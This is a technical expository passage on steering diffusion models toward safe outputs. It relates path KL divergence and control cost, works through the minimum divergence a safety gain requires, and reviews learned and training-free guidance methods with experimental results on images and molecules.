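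$$\frac{\|\sigma u\Delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2\Delta}=\tfrac12\|u\|^2\Delta.$$

The KL divergence over a whole path is the sum of these per-step contributions, averaged over the states that the *steered* sampler visits. As the step size shrinks to zero, this sum becomes the control cost.

Girsanov's theorem reaches the same result directly in continuous time. It gives the probability ratio between two diffusions that have the same noise but different drifts. Write $\mathbb{P}$ for the distribution of base paths and $\mathbb{P}^u$ for that of steered paths. Along a steered path,

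$$\log\frac{d\mathbb{P}^u}{d\mathbb{P}}=\int_0^1u\cdot dB_t+\int_0^1\tfrac12\|u\|^2\,dt.$$

The first integral averages to zero, because each bit of jitter is independent of the control chosen just before it. Taking the expectation leaves

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathbb{P}^u\,\|\,\mathbb{P})=\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\tfrac12\|u(X_t,t)\|^2\,dt.$$

If the two samplers draw their starting noise from different distributions, the KL divergence between those distributions adds to the right side.

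*One for All, All for One* (2026), which applies the formula to several diffusion models steered together, assumes Novikov's condition, which keeps the control from being too large too often. Guidance toward a hard safe set can violate this condition, because the control grows without limit near the boundary as time runs out. When the base process is plain Brownian motion, *Representation formula for the entropy and functional inequalities* (Lehec, 2010) shows that the control cost is still an upper bound on the KL divergence without the condition. The proof switches the control off once it has used a fixed amount of energy, then raises that amount.

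The argument does not require the control $u$ to be optimal. A program can therefore take any guidance term $g$ that a sampler adds to the score, multiply it by $(\sigma^2/2+\eta_t)/\sigma$ to get the control, and sum $\tfrac12\|u\|^2\Delta$ over the sampling steps. At the memoryless noise level, each step contributes $\tfrac12\sigma^2\|g\|^2\Delta$. The sum for a single run is random, but its average over many runs estimates the path KL. The calculation uses only quantities the sampler has already computed. With Euler–Maruyama steps, the per-step formula is exact even when the steps are large.

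The control cost depends on which model is taken as the base. Classifier-free guidance at $w=3$ adds three times the difference between the conditional and unconditional scores to the unconditional score, which is the same as adding twice that difference to the conditional score. At the same states, the cost is therefore 2.25 times as large when the unconditional model is the base. For safety, the prompted model is usually the right base because it is what would run without steering.

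### From paths to outputs

Users see the finished sample and not the path that led to it. Discarding the path can only reduce the KL divergence, by the data processing inequality, which Lu proves for any function of the data. The chain rule for KL divergence shows what is lost:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths})=\mathrm{KL}(\text{outputs})+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{paths given the output})\big].$$

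The last term compares the steered paths that end at a given output with the base paths that end there. It is zero only if steering changes how often the sampler reaches each output but not the distribution of paths leading to it. Lehec states this condition as a requirement that the probability ratio $d\mathbb{P}^u/d\mathbb{P}$ depend only on the output.

Under the memoryless schedule, the exact optimal control meets this condition because the $h_0(X_0)$ in its probability ratio is constant. In the previous section's Gaussian example, with $\beta=2$, the control cost was 2 nats, which equals the KL divergence of $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$ from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$.

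With a poor guidance term, the control cost can be far larger than the output KL. The crude sampler from the same example used $\beta\nabla r$ in place of $\nabla\log h_t$. If it starts at $t=0.01$, to avoid the infinite noise at time 0, the mean ends at 3.10 instead of 2. The output KL is then 4.8 nats, while the control cost is 14.5. As the start time moves closer to 0, the control cost grows without limit, while the output KL settles at 4.9. The extra control cost comes from strong pushes near the start, and the base sampler later removes most of their effect.

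Han (2026) proves in *Displacement Moments and Path-Terminal Separation in Brownian Interpolant Sampling* that almost all of the KL divergence between paths can be absent from the outputs. The paper compares a process with an $N$-step approximation of it, without steering. In one example, the KL divergence between paths stays at the same order of magnitude as $N$ grows, while the KL divergence between outputs shrinks at least as fast as $1/N^2$. The original paths retain information about their starting points that the approximation loses, but that information isn't needed to produce the outputs.

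The running sum is an upper limit on how far steering moves the output distribution. If the sum is low, the distribution must have moved little, but when it is high, steering may have changed the sampler's intermediate steps much more than its final outputs.

### The least cost of a safety gain

Suppose the target is the base distribution restricted to a safe set. Every safe output becomes more probable by the same factor, $1/\Pr(\text{safe})$, and the log of that factor is the KL divergence:

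$$\mathrm{KL}=-\log\Pr(\text{safe}).$$

A model that is safe 95% of the time moves by 0.05 nats, and one that is safe half of the time by 0.69.

Steering requires a larger KL divergence from the base model when the starting noise influences the output. In the previous section's example, two equally likely starting noises had safe rates of 10% and 90%. The control has to make the outputs from each one safe separately, which takes an average of $\tfrac12(-\log0.1-\log0.9)=1.20$ nats. Conditioning the outputs directly would take only 0.69 nats, because the overall safe rate is 50%. The memoryless schedule avoids the extra divergence by making the output independent of the starting noise.

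Most safety methods reduce unsafe outputs without eliminating them. Let the base model be unsafe at rate $\varepsilon$ and the steered model at rate $\delta$. Replace each output by its verdict, safe or unsafe. By data processing, this cannot increase the KL divergence, so

$$\mathrm{KL}\;\ge\;\delta\log\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}+(1-\delta)\log\frac{1-\delta}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

No steering method can get below this limit, because its derivation depends only on the two rates. Reweighting attains the limit by multiplying the probability of every unsafe output by $\delta/\varepsilon$ and of every safe one by $(1-\delta)/(1-\varepsilon)$. The result is a tilted distribution whose reward is 1 for safe outputs and 0 for unsafe ones. The table gives the limit in nats.

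| Base unsafe rate | Down to 1% | Down to 0.1% | Down to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.025 | 0.046 | 0.051 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 98.3% | 3.98 | 4.06 | 4.07 |

How far steering must shift the output distribution depends mainly on how often the base model is already safe. Reducing unsafe outputs from 0.1% to zero adds almost nothing to that shift, at least when the steering is ideal.

The rate in the last row comes from an experiment by Jaiswal and Farooque. Their rarest constraint required an unusually large amount of red in small images, and the base model met it 1.7% of the time. The experiment didn't test safety, but a model could have a similarly low safe rate on a prompt written to draw out unsafe pictures. Making the model safe on such a prompt takes about 80 times as many nats as on a prompt where its pictures are already safe 95% of the time.

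Practical guidance can move the output distribution much further from the base than a safety target requires. Let the base distribution be $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ and call outputs above 1.645 unsafe, which is 5% of them. Reweighting outputs by whether they are safe can reduce the unsafe rate to 0.1% with a KL divergence from the base of only 0.046 nats. Shifting the whole Gaussian left by 1.445 achieves the same rate, but the divergence is $1.445^2/2\approx1.04$ nats, more than 20 times as much.

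| | Reweighting | Shifting |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.046 | 1.04 |
| Mean output (base: 0) | −0.11 | −1.45 |
| Share of outputs below 0 (base: 50%) | 52.6% | 92.6% |
| Largest change in any event's probability | 4.9 points | 53 points |
| Pinsker's limit on that change | 15 points | 72 points |

Shifting gives the exact tilted distribution for the reward $r(x)=-x$ with $\beta=1.445$, which is what the optimal control for that reward produces. The waste comes from the reward rather than the control, because the reward keeps rising as $x$ falls, even far inside the safe region, where smaller values add no safety. Steering an image model with a graded harm score can likewise move harmless pictures toward still more harmless ones. Guidance that meets a safety target with the least control effort leaves a sample alone when it is almost certain to end up safe.

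### What else can change

Limiting KL divergence also limits side effects, because Pinsker's bound of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ on changes in probability also applies to events unrelated to safety, such as whether a picture shows a dog. For quantities that range from 0 to some maximum, *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses the corresponding bound on changes in the average, which is the maximum times $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At a KL of 0.046 nats, the average of a quality rating from 0 to 10 can change by at most 1.5 points. Path KL is at least as large as output KL, so using the measured control cost in the formula also gives a valid guarantee.

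The guarantee is uninformative above 2 nats, because the limit then exceeds 100 percentage points. Below that, it is still loose for reweighting by a verdict, where the largest possible change equals the reduction in the unsafe rate. Properties statistically independent of the verdict in the base model do not change at all.

Pinsker's inequality also limits absolute changes in probability, not relative ones. If the base model produces a visibly broken picture once in 10,000 tries, a steered model could do so once in 100 tries with a KL divergence from the base model of only 0.036 nats, less than the 0.046 nats of the ideal safety correction in the example. Any rare harm that the classifier does not detect could become more frequent in the same way.

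### Selection and rejection as yardsticks

Is 1 nat a lot? One way to tell is to compare guidance with best-of-$n$, which draws $n$ outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If no two outputs have the same reward, the kept output's rank $U$ among all possible outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, has density $nU^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the expected logarithm of that density:

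$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log U]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This formula gives 0.19 nats for $n=2$, 1.8 for $n=16$ and 3.6 for $n=100$. Aminian and colleagues present it as an upper bound, which was first proved for a finite set of outputs with distinct rewards and later extended to rewards with ties. The formula is exact when the reward is continuous, and ties make the true value smaller.

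By this measure, the shifted Gaussian is about as far from its base as best-of-7 sampling is from its own. Conditioning on an event with probability 1.7% moves the distribution as far as best-of-160 sampling does.

Best-of-n sampling can move the output distribution much less when the reward scores all safe outputs equally. Suppose 5% of outputs are unsafe and the reward is a yes/no safety verdict, with ties broken at random. Best-of-3 then returns an unsafe output only if all three draws are unsafe, which happens 0.0125% of the time. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.05 nats, the least possible for that rate. If the reward is instead a detailed score, without ties, that ranks every safe output above every unsafe one, the unsafe rate is the same but the divergence rises to 0.43 nats, because the procedure also selects among the safe outputs.

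Best-of-$n$ raises the average reward with close to the smallest possible KL divergence from the base model. When rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, best-of-2 reaches an average of 0.667 with a divergence of 0.193 nats, while the minimum, achieved by the tilted distribution, is 0.173. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) narrow the gap by drawing $n$ at random, as one plus a Poisson variable. Their calculations put this variant within 0.007 nats of the tilted distribution at the same average reward. A guided sampler that needs several times the divergence of best-of-$n$ to reach the same average reward therefore has a lot of room for improvement. The same paper also shows that the quality one cares about can fall while the reward and the KL divergence both keep rising.

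Rejection sampling, which redraws until an output passes the safety check, is the baseline for comparing computation. It needs $1/\Pr(\text{safe})$ draws on average. This equals $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of the base distribution restricted to safe outputs from the unrestricted one, so 4.07 nats means about 59 draws. In *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, Guo, Tang and Xu (2026) call rejection sampling prohibitive for rare events and propose guidance that needs only one sampler run per output once the guidance term is trained.

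Jaiswal and Farooque found that rejection took 53 to 55 times as much sampling time per satisfactory image as guidance on the constraint that the base model met 1.7% of the time. However, 1% to 4.5% of the guided images still failed the check. On constraints that the base model met 30.8% and 22.5% of the time, guidance was 3.0 and 4.2 times faster, respectively. A guided step in these experiments took about 6% longer than an unguided one. If the base model is safe 95% of the time, rejection needs only 1.05 draws on average, so guidance would save no time.

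The case for guidance is strongest on prompts where the base model usually produces unsafe outputs, and any safe sampler must also differ most from the base model on these prompts.

### When the sampler earns its reward

A total does not show which part of sampling was worth paying for. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Steepest Guidance*, split both the reward and the cost over time. Let $m_t(x)=\mathbb{E}[r(X_1)\mid X_t=x]$ be the average reward that a state would go on to earn if steering stopped there. Without steering, $m_t(X_t)$ stays constant on average. With it, the average rises at the rate $\sigma u\cdot\nabla m_t$. Adding up over time gives, for any guidance term,

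$$\text{reward gain}=\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\sigma u\cdot\nabla m_t\,dt,\qquad \text{path KL}=\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\tfrac12\|u\|^2\,dt,$$

with both averages over the states that the steered sampler visits. A push earns reward only to the extent that it points along $\nabla m_t$, but it costs the same in every direction.

When the crude Gaussian sampler starts at $t=0.01$, it incurs 82% of its control cost before $t=0.25$ but gets only 35% of its reward gain there. The optimal control for the same reward incurs 80% of its cost between $t=0.25$ and $t=0.75$. Early on, $\nabla m_t$ is small, so steering gains little reward relative to its control cost.

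Maximising $\beta$ times the immediate gain minus the immediate cost gives $u=\beta\sigma\nabla m_t$, which Takakura and colleagues call steepest guidance. Substituting it into the two formulas yields

$$\text{reward gain}=\beta\Gamma,\qquad \text{path KL}=\frac{\beta^2\Gamma}{2},\qquad \Gamma=\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\sigma^2\|\nabla m_t\|^2\,dt.$$

Steering raises the reward by an average of $2/\beta$ units per nat, so stronger steering gains less reward per nat. For weak steering under the memoryless schedule, $\Gamma$ is close to the variance of the reward in the base model. A reward that hardly varies between outputs therefore takes many nats to raise.

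The result also leaves room for error in choosing $\beta$. If we score a sampler by its average reward minus $1/\beta_0$ times its output KL, steepest guidance scores at least as well as no steering for every $\beta$ up to $2\beta_0$, because the output KL cannot exceed the path KL.

Steepest guidance differs from the optimal control because $m_t$ is computed as if steering stopped now, whereas $h_t$ accounts for the steering still to come. The two coincide for weak steering and in the linear Gaussian example. Takakura and colleagues tested the difference on a mixture of two Gaussians, centred at −3 and 3, with a reward of 10 for positive outputs and 0 for negative ones. Steepest guidance moved the outputs to the positive side but gave their distribution the wrong shape. A version that also penalises distance from the base distribution came close to the correct shape, but it raises the sampler's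 noise level, so Girsanov's formula no longer applies. The noise level can be determined from a continuous path, so changing it makes the path KL infinite, although the output KL can remain finite.

The image experiments do not compare reward gained per nat of KL, because an image model's output KL cannot be measured directly. They instead use a model of human preferences to score how well the images still fit the prompt, which is a reasonable check but not a measure of KL.

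### What KL divergence misses

KL divergence depends on the probabilities of outputs, not on what they look like. Lu gives the extreme case of a distribution that always produces one point. If that point moves slightly, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is infinite, while a transport distance such as the Wasserstein distance stays tiny. In practice, high-dimensional outputs such as images can have a large KL divergence even when nobody can see the change. A 256 by 256 colour image has 196,608 values. If these were independent Gaussians, shifting each by 5% of its standard deviation would give a KL divergence of 246 nats, and few people would notice the difference.

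A sampler can lose much of its diversity while staying close to the base model in KL divergence. The divergence is 0.69 nats whether the sampler drops a random half of the model's picture types, drops every picture of a woman from a prompt that produces men and women equally often, or removes the unsafe half of the outputs. At 4.07 nats, a sampler could have restricted itself to a varied set of safe pictures, or it could have collapsed onto one picture type that made up 1.7% of the base model's output.

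Jaiswal and Farooque saw this kind of loss when they steered a molecule generator toward a filter for drug-like properties. At the largest guidance scale, the share of molecules passing rose from 54.3% to 99.5%, while the share of distinct molecules fell from 98.0% to 63.2%. On one image constraint, every sample already passed at a scale of 5. Tripling the scale could not raise the pass rate, and it worsened the Fréchet inception distance to real images that met the constraint from 58 to 93. Another guidance rule gave every push the same size before scaling. Its samples also passed every check but included only a few types of image. The pass rate does not detect these losses, so an evaluation needs a separate measure of variety.

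Averages over prompts hide harm concentrated on a few of them. Suppose 99 prompts in 100 are ordinary, with a base safe rate of 99.9%, and one is adversarial, with a safe rate of 1.7%. Making all outputs safe requires an average KL divergence from the base model of 0.04 nats, which looks like a mild intervention, but nearly all of that divergence comes from the adversarial prompt. A sampler that corrects only the ordinary prompts has an average KL of 0.001 nats and an average unsafe rate of about 1%, yet its outputs on the adversarial prompt are still unsafe 98.3% of the time. Detecting this failure requires measuring both the KL divergence and the unsafe rate for each prompt.

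## Training a predictor of whether a sample will end up safe

Steering toward a hard safe set $C$ with the least effort requires the h-function $h_t(x)=\Pr(X_1\in C\mid X_t=x)$, the probability that a half-finished sample ends up safe. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real image model, but a small network can learn it from finished samples labelled safe or unsafe.

### Learning from labels on finished samples

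Take a finished sample $X_1$ with label $Y=1$ if it is safe and $Y=0$ if not. Pick a random time $t$, add noise to get $X_t=a_tX_1+c_tZ$, and train a network $h_\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h_\theta(X_t,t)-Y)^2\big].$$

Many different finished samples could have produced the same noisy state. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average label of those samples, which is the probability that the finished sample is safe. The same prediction also minimises cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Jaiswal and Farooque train their predictors this way, so they say that their estimator is equivalent to a classifier trained on noisy inputs.

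The safety check doesn't need to be differentiable, because it is used only to label the training data. Training doesn't run the base model. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the predictor has about 676,000 parameters and trains in under eight minutes on one GPU.

At each sampling step, the sampler evaluates the network, differentiates $\log(h_\theta+10^{-8})$ with respect to the noisy sample, and adds $w$ times the gradient to the score, as in classifier guidance. The constant $10^{-8}$ keeps the logarithm finite.

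### How hard to push

Applying Tweedie's identity once to the safe samples and once to all samples, and subtracting, gives

$$\nabla\log h_t(x)=\frac{a_t}{c_t^2}\Big(\mathbb{E}[X_1\mid X_t=x,\,X_1\in C]-\mathbb{E}[X_1\mid X_t=x]\Big).$$

The push points from the average completion toward the average *safe* completion. Splitting the last average into safe and unsafe completions, with means $m_{\text{safe}}$ and $m_{\text{unsafe}}$, turns this into

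$$\nabla\log h_t(x)=\frac{a_t}{c_t^2}\,\big(1-h_t(x)\big)\,\big(m_{\text{safe}}-m_{\text{unsafe}}\big).$$

Near pure noise, $a_t$ is close to zero and the push fades. Jaiswal and Farooque prove that the average of $h_t(X_t)$ equals the overall safe rate at every noise level, and that its variance never rises as noise increases and falls to zero in the limit. On handwritten digits, the variance of the learned $h$ fell by a factor of 492 between noise levels 100 and 900 out of 1,000. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of classifiers at level 750 was within 1.3 percentage points of always guessing the more common label. A better network would not help much there, because the noisy image contains almost no information about the outcome.

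At a fixed noise level, the push also depends on the probability $h$ that the sample will end up safe. Suppose the only outputs are $-1$ (unsafe) and $+1$ (safe), with $a_t=t$ and $c_t=1-t$. At $t=1/2$, the push is $4(1-h)$, which is 3.6 for a sample with a 10% chance of ending up safe and 0.4 for one with a 90% chance. The slope $\nabla h$ is 0.36 in both cases, so the ninefold difference comes entirely from the factor $1/h$ in $\nabla\log h=\nabla h/h$.

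Some guidance methods discard this factor by rescaling every gradient to the same length. To measure how much worse this makes guidance, Jaiswal and Farooque kept the direction of each push but set its size to the average for that noise level. They used two constraints on CIFAR-10 images: more than 5% of pixels are clearly red, and the upper half is brighter than the lower half by a set margin. The table gives the percentage of images that met each constraint at $w=2$, as a range over three separately trained classifiers.

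| Size of push | Red pixels | Bright upper half |
|---|---|---|
| $\nabla\log h$ unchanged | 98.2–99.0 | 98.5–99.7 |
| Equal for all samples | 79.7–80.8 | 81.2–82.7 |
| Proportional to $1/h$ | 86.2–89.0 | 91.6–94.5 |

Equal pushes did 17.0 to 18.5 points worse, with almost no change in image quality. Restoring the factor $1/h$ alone recovered 35% to 46% of the loss on the first constraint and 60% to 69% on the second. The rest of the loss comes from differences in the slope of $h$ between samples. Equal pushes also did worse in all 26 other configurations, by 1.1 to 22.4 points, with the smallest losses for a molecular constraint and for pictures of cats.

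### Results on images and molecules

The learned predictor works well on simple visual properties and less well on what a picture shows.

| Constraint | Unguided | Guided | Scale $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: red pixels | 31.3% | 100.0% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10: low colour saturation | 16.8% | 95.9% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10: ship | 7.2% | 87.5% | 15 |
| CIFAR-10: cat | 14.2% | 71.5% | 15 |
| QM9: drug-likeness filter | 54.3% | 96.8% | 10 |
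| Stable Diffusion 1.5: greyscale | 7.2% | 60.0% | 75 |

A separate classifier evaluated the ships and cats. These two rows are probably the better guide to safety, since nudity and violence depend on an image's content rather than its pixel statistics. On the pixel constraints, a classifier of the same size as the squared-error network, trained on the same labels and used without rescaling, did about as well. This is expected if both estimate the same function.

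QM9 is a collection of small organic molecules, and the filter limits a molecule's weight and its capacity for hydrogen bonds. The main baseline there was candidate selection, which draws several possible next states at every step, predicts the finished sample from each, and keeps the state whose prediction scores best. With five candidates, 96.0% of its molecules passed the filter and 97.8% were distinct. Guidance had nearly the same pass rate, but only 83.2% of its molecules were distinct. However, candidate selection took 7.4 times as long per molecule as the base model's usual sampler, whereas guidance adds only one small network evaluation and its gradient to each step.

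To steer the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5, Jaiswal and Farooque labelled 30,000 photographs as greyscale or not (6.1% were) and trained the predictor on 28,500 of them in about five minutes. They generated images from 200 photo captions with a 50-step deterministic sampler. Guidance raised the share of greyscale images from 7.2% to 33.1% at $w=10$ and to 60.0% at $w=75$. A standard measure of how well images match their captions barely changed, and time per image rose from 0.81 to 1.03 seconds. Candidate selection reached only 9.0% and took 16 times as long as guidance.

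Unequal pushes showed no advantage here. The matched classifier with rescaled gradients reached 65.1% at $w=10$, better than the learned predictor at any scale tested, although it fell to 24.7% at $w=75$. The two methods also differed in how the push varied over time, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of equal pushes, and Jaiswal and Farooque do not extend their CIFAR-10 finding to Stable Diffusion.

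### Why some samples still fail

In theory, the exact h-transform puts every sample in the safe set. Jaiswal and Farooque checked this on a two-dimensional example where they could compute $h$ exactly. At $w=1$, all 2,000 guided samples ended in the set, compared with 38.6% without guidance. With the learned predictor on CIFAR-10, only 80.3% of samples ended in the set for red pixels and 90.9% for the bright upper half at the same scale. The larger scales in the table make up for some of the error in the learned guidance, but the samples no longer follow the intended distribution.

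Some failures come from the last part of sampling, where the exact push can grow without limit. A trained network has a finite slope and the sampler takes finite steps, so the actual push can be too weak or come too late. The network may also put the boundary in the wrong place. The red-pixel predictor misclassified 5.7% of test images even with no noise added.

The larger experiments depart further from the theory. On QM9, the guidance changed the atoms' features but not the bonds between them. On Stable Diffusion, the predictor was not given the prompt, so it estimated the chance that a typical photograph is greyscale. For a prompt asking for a red bus, the true chance is much lower and the correct guidance is different. A safety predictor trained on general images would have the same problem with prompts that ask for unsafe content.

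When Guo and colleagues steered an exponential distribution with mean 1 toward values above 1, about 9% of the samples still fell below 1, compared with 63% in the base distribution. They describe this soft enforcement as more realistic for simulating hospital queues, but if the threshold were a safety constraint, about 9% of samples would violate it.

### Why an accurate probability can give bad guidance

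The training loss measures errors in $h$, but the sampler uses the gradient of $\log h$, which can be far off even when $h$ is accurate. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 throughout some region and the network outputs $0.5+0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$. The predicted probability is never off by more than 0.001, but the gradient of its log, which should be zero, swings between about $-20$ and $20$.

Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, construct classifiers of this kind whose excess loss shrinks to zero while the guidance error grows without limit. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the excess loss, which is the average KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the classifier's. They prove that if the classifier is as smooth as the true probabilities are assumed to be, the mean squared error of the guidance is at most $d\,\varepsilon$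 up to constants and logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. To halve this bound, training must cut the excess loss to a quarter. They also give an example that attains this rate, so no proof can improve it under the same conditions. Developers choosing a safety classifier for guidance should therefore compare smoothness as well as accuracy.

Direct measurements of the gradient are rare because they require many completions of each noisy state. Jaiswal and Farooque ran 1,000 completions per state for handwritten digits and compared the measured direction with the learned one. The learned direction was clearly informative but far from exact. At noise levels from 400 upward, its average cosine with the measured direction was 0.47 to 0.54, an angle of roughly 60 degrees. Some of the disagreement comes from error in the measured direction, which can rest on as few as ten successful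 completions.

Guo and colleagues learn the gradient separately. Their first network, $h_\phi$, uses what they call the martingale loss,

$$\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\big(h_\phi(X_t,t)-\mathbf{1}(X_1\in C)\big)^2dt,$$

where the expectation is over runs of the base sampler and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the run ends safe. The name refers to the fact that the true $h_t(X_t)$ is a martingale: it stays constant on average along unsteered paths. This is the same regression as before, with the model's own half-finished samples in place of noised data.

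The second network learns $\nabla h$ from how $h$ and the sample move together. Over a short step, the noise moves the sample by $\sigma\sqrt\Delta\,\xi$ and changes $h$ by about $\sigma\sqrt\Delta\,\nabla h\cdot\xi$. The product of these two changes averages to $\sigma^2\Delta\,\nabla h$. The covariation loss therefore trains a network $q$ to predict

$$\frac{\big(h_\phi(X_{t+\Delta},t+\Delta)-h_\phi(X_t,t)\big)\big(X_{t+\Delta}-X_t\big)}{\sigma^2\Delta},$$

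and the sampler uses $q/h_\phi$ as its guidance term.

This helps less than it seems to, because the formula uses $h_\phi$ in place of the true $h$, which is unknown. As the steps shrink, the best $q$ approaches $\nabla h_\phi$, the gradient of the first network with all its wiggles. With steps of finite size, the product averages the gradient over the possible next states, which smooths out any wiggles narrower than the jitter. The benefit depends on that smoothing and on the smoothness of $q$ itself. Guo and colleagues give no explicit bound on the error in $q$ that comes from $h_\phi$.

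The experimental results are also mixed. For a two-dimensional Gaussian restricted to a corner region, the second network reduced the Wasserstein distance to the correct distribution from 0.35 to 0.08. On the returns of four US stocks, conditioned on a sharp fall in Tesla's price, the simpler method matched the real data better because errors in $h_\phi$ carried over into $q$. However, the simpler method needed guidance scales of 150 to 400 instead of the theoretical value of 1, so its learned log-gradient was probably much too weak.

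Another approach is to fit $h$ to noised samples by least squares with a penalty on steep gradients. Chang, Duan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching*, and prove that both the fitted function and its gradient converge to the true ones as the training set grows. If the data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, the convergence rate depends on the dimension of that subspace, not on the number of pixels.

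The guarantees require the weight $e^{\beta r}$ to stay above some positive number, as Jaiswal and Farooque point out. A hard constraint violates this because it gives unsafe outputs zero weight. Giving them a small weight instead, such as 0.01, satisfies the requirement but changes the target. If the base model is unsafe half of the time, 1% of the target's outputs are unsafe, and on a prompt where the base model is unsafe 98.3% of the time, 37% are.

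### Separating score error from guidance error

Even perfect guidance cannot correct a base model that has learned the data badly. Guo and colleagues bound the two errors separately. Let $\rho$ be the share of the data that is safe, and let $e_t$ be the error in the learned guidance term. Expressed through the control cost, their bound on the total variation distance (the largest gap in any event's probability) between the steered outputs and the safe part of the data is

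$$\frac{3}{2\rho}\,\mathrm{TV}(p,\,p_{\text{data}})+\sqrt{\frac{K}{2}},\qquad K=\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\tfrac12\sigma^2\|e_t\|^2dt.$$

The first term is the base model's error multiplied by a factor that is 1.6 when 95% of the data is safe and 150 when 1% is safe. The second term comes from applying Pinsker's inequality to $K$, the KL divergence between exactly steered paths and actual ones.

$K$ also gives a simpler bound for safety alone. Exact steering always ends in the safe set, so by the data processing inequality the learned sampler ends there with probability at least $e^{-K}$. To guarantee 99% safety, this bound requires $K$ to be at most about 0.01 nats.

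It is hard to know whether a trained predictor meets such a limit, because $K$ averages the error over the states that the *exactly steered* sampler visits, while training averages it over unsteered states. Under the memoryless schedule, steering multiplies the density of a state by $h_t(x)/\Pr(\text{safe})$, so an error can count up to $1/\Pr(\text{safe})$ times as much as it did in training. This matters most on prompts where the base model is rarely safe. Guo and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the error is small everywhere, and conjecture that a flexible enough network achieves this.

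They also prove a bound in Wasserstein distance and describe it as free of the factor $1/\rho$. The bound assumes that the data distribution has a single peak, which is not true of image collections. It also assumes that the average of $h^{-3/2}$ over steered states is at most some constant. By Jensen's inequality, that constant must be at least $\rho^{-3/2}$, or 1,000 when 1% of the data is safe, so the rarity of safe outputs still affects the result.

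### Probabilities under the data and under the model

A predictor trained on noised, labelled data estimates the probability that a noisy state came from a safe data point, while one trained on runs of the sampler estimates the probability that this sampler will produce a safe sample from that state. The two probabilities match if the score is exact and the sampler's steps are fine enough. Jaiswal and Farooque show that otherwise the difference depends on the error in the base model's score along its paths.

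Exact steering of a real sampler requires the second function, because only that one stays constant on average along the sampler's own paths. Learning it also takes more computation. In a comparison on handwritten digits, labelling 5,000 complete runs took 5 million evaluations of the base model, while noising labelled data took none.

On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 sampling steps, the red-pixel predictor's probabilities were off by 0.051 on average, both on noised data and on the model's own half-finished samples. With 100 steps, the model's unguided rate of red images rose from 31.5% to 46.0%, and the predictor's average error on the model's samples rose to 0.155. Guidance at $w=2$ still satisfied the constraint 99.5% of the time. The mismatch between noised data and the model's samples may matter more for safety, where the prompts of greatest concern can produce images very unlike the training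 data.

### Several constraints at once

Suppose an output must satisfy two constraints, each with its own predictor. If the two outcomes are independent given the noisy state at every time, the probability of satisfying both is the product $h^{(1)}_t h^{(2)}_t$. The log-gradient of this product is the sum of the two predictors' log-gradients, so adding the two guidance terms at $w=1$ is exact.

Safety categories often overlap, which breaks this condition. In the extreme case of two predictors for the same constraint, adding their gradients doubles the correct guidance, as a guidance scale of 2 would. When constraints conflict, the product of their predicted probabilities overstates the chance of satisfying both. A single predictor trained on whether a sample passes every check doesn't need this condition, but its training requires enough examples that pass them all, and each combination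 of checks needs a new predictor.

Adding gradients can still work when the condition fails. Red pixels and low saturation conflict, and only 1.3% of CIFAR-10 images satisfy both, compared with 6.7% if they were independent. Guidance with the summed gradients raised the joint rate from 0.5% to 83.4% at $w=10$. The QM9 filter and a requirement that the molecule contain a ring are nearly independent in the base model, and the same method raised their joint rate from 39.6% to 78.3% at $w=20$. Jaiswal and Farooque caution that success with one conflicting pair does not show that arbitrary constraints can be combined this way.

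## Guidance estimated during sampling, and its bias

Training-free guidance avoids the labelled samples and new training run that a trained safety predictor needs for every constraint. At each step, the sampler predicts the finished sample from the half-finished one, scores the prediction with an existing reward model and follows the gradient of that score. The resulting estimate of the optimal control is biased, and the bias grows with the reward strength.

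### Scoring a predicted sample

The cheapest prediction is the average finished sample, which follows from rearranging Tweedie's identity:

$$\hat x(x,t)=\mathbb{E}[X_1\mid X_t=x]=\frac{x+c_t^2\,s(x,t)}{a_t}.$$

The network already computes the score, so the prediction $\hat x(x,t)$ requires no extra network evaluation. Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS), the best-known method of this kind, adds $\beta\nabla r(\hat x(x,t))$ to the score. Computing that gradient does require extra work, because the sampler has to backpropagate through both the reward model and the diffusion network at every step.

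*ReGuidance* (Karan, Shah and Chen, 2025) describes DPS as replacing the expectation inside $h_t$ with a point mass at the average. Early in sampling, that average can blend very different images. If a noisy state could become either a nude or a landscape, the safety classifier scores a blend of the two that the model would never produce.

Alternatively, the sampler can simulate $k$ random completions $X^{(1)},\dots,X^{(k)}$ of the current state and average their exponentiated rewards:

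$$\hat h_t(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k e^{\beta r(X^{(i)})}.$$

This plug-in estimate uses $\nabla\log\hat h_t$ as the guidance term. The average $\hat h_t$ is unbiased, but taking its logarithm introduces bias, so Takakura and colleagues conclude that, in general, no finite number of completions gives an unbiased estimate of the optimal guidance.

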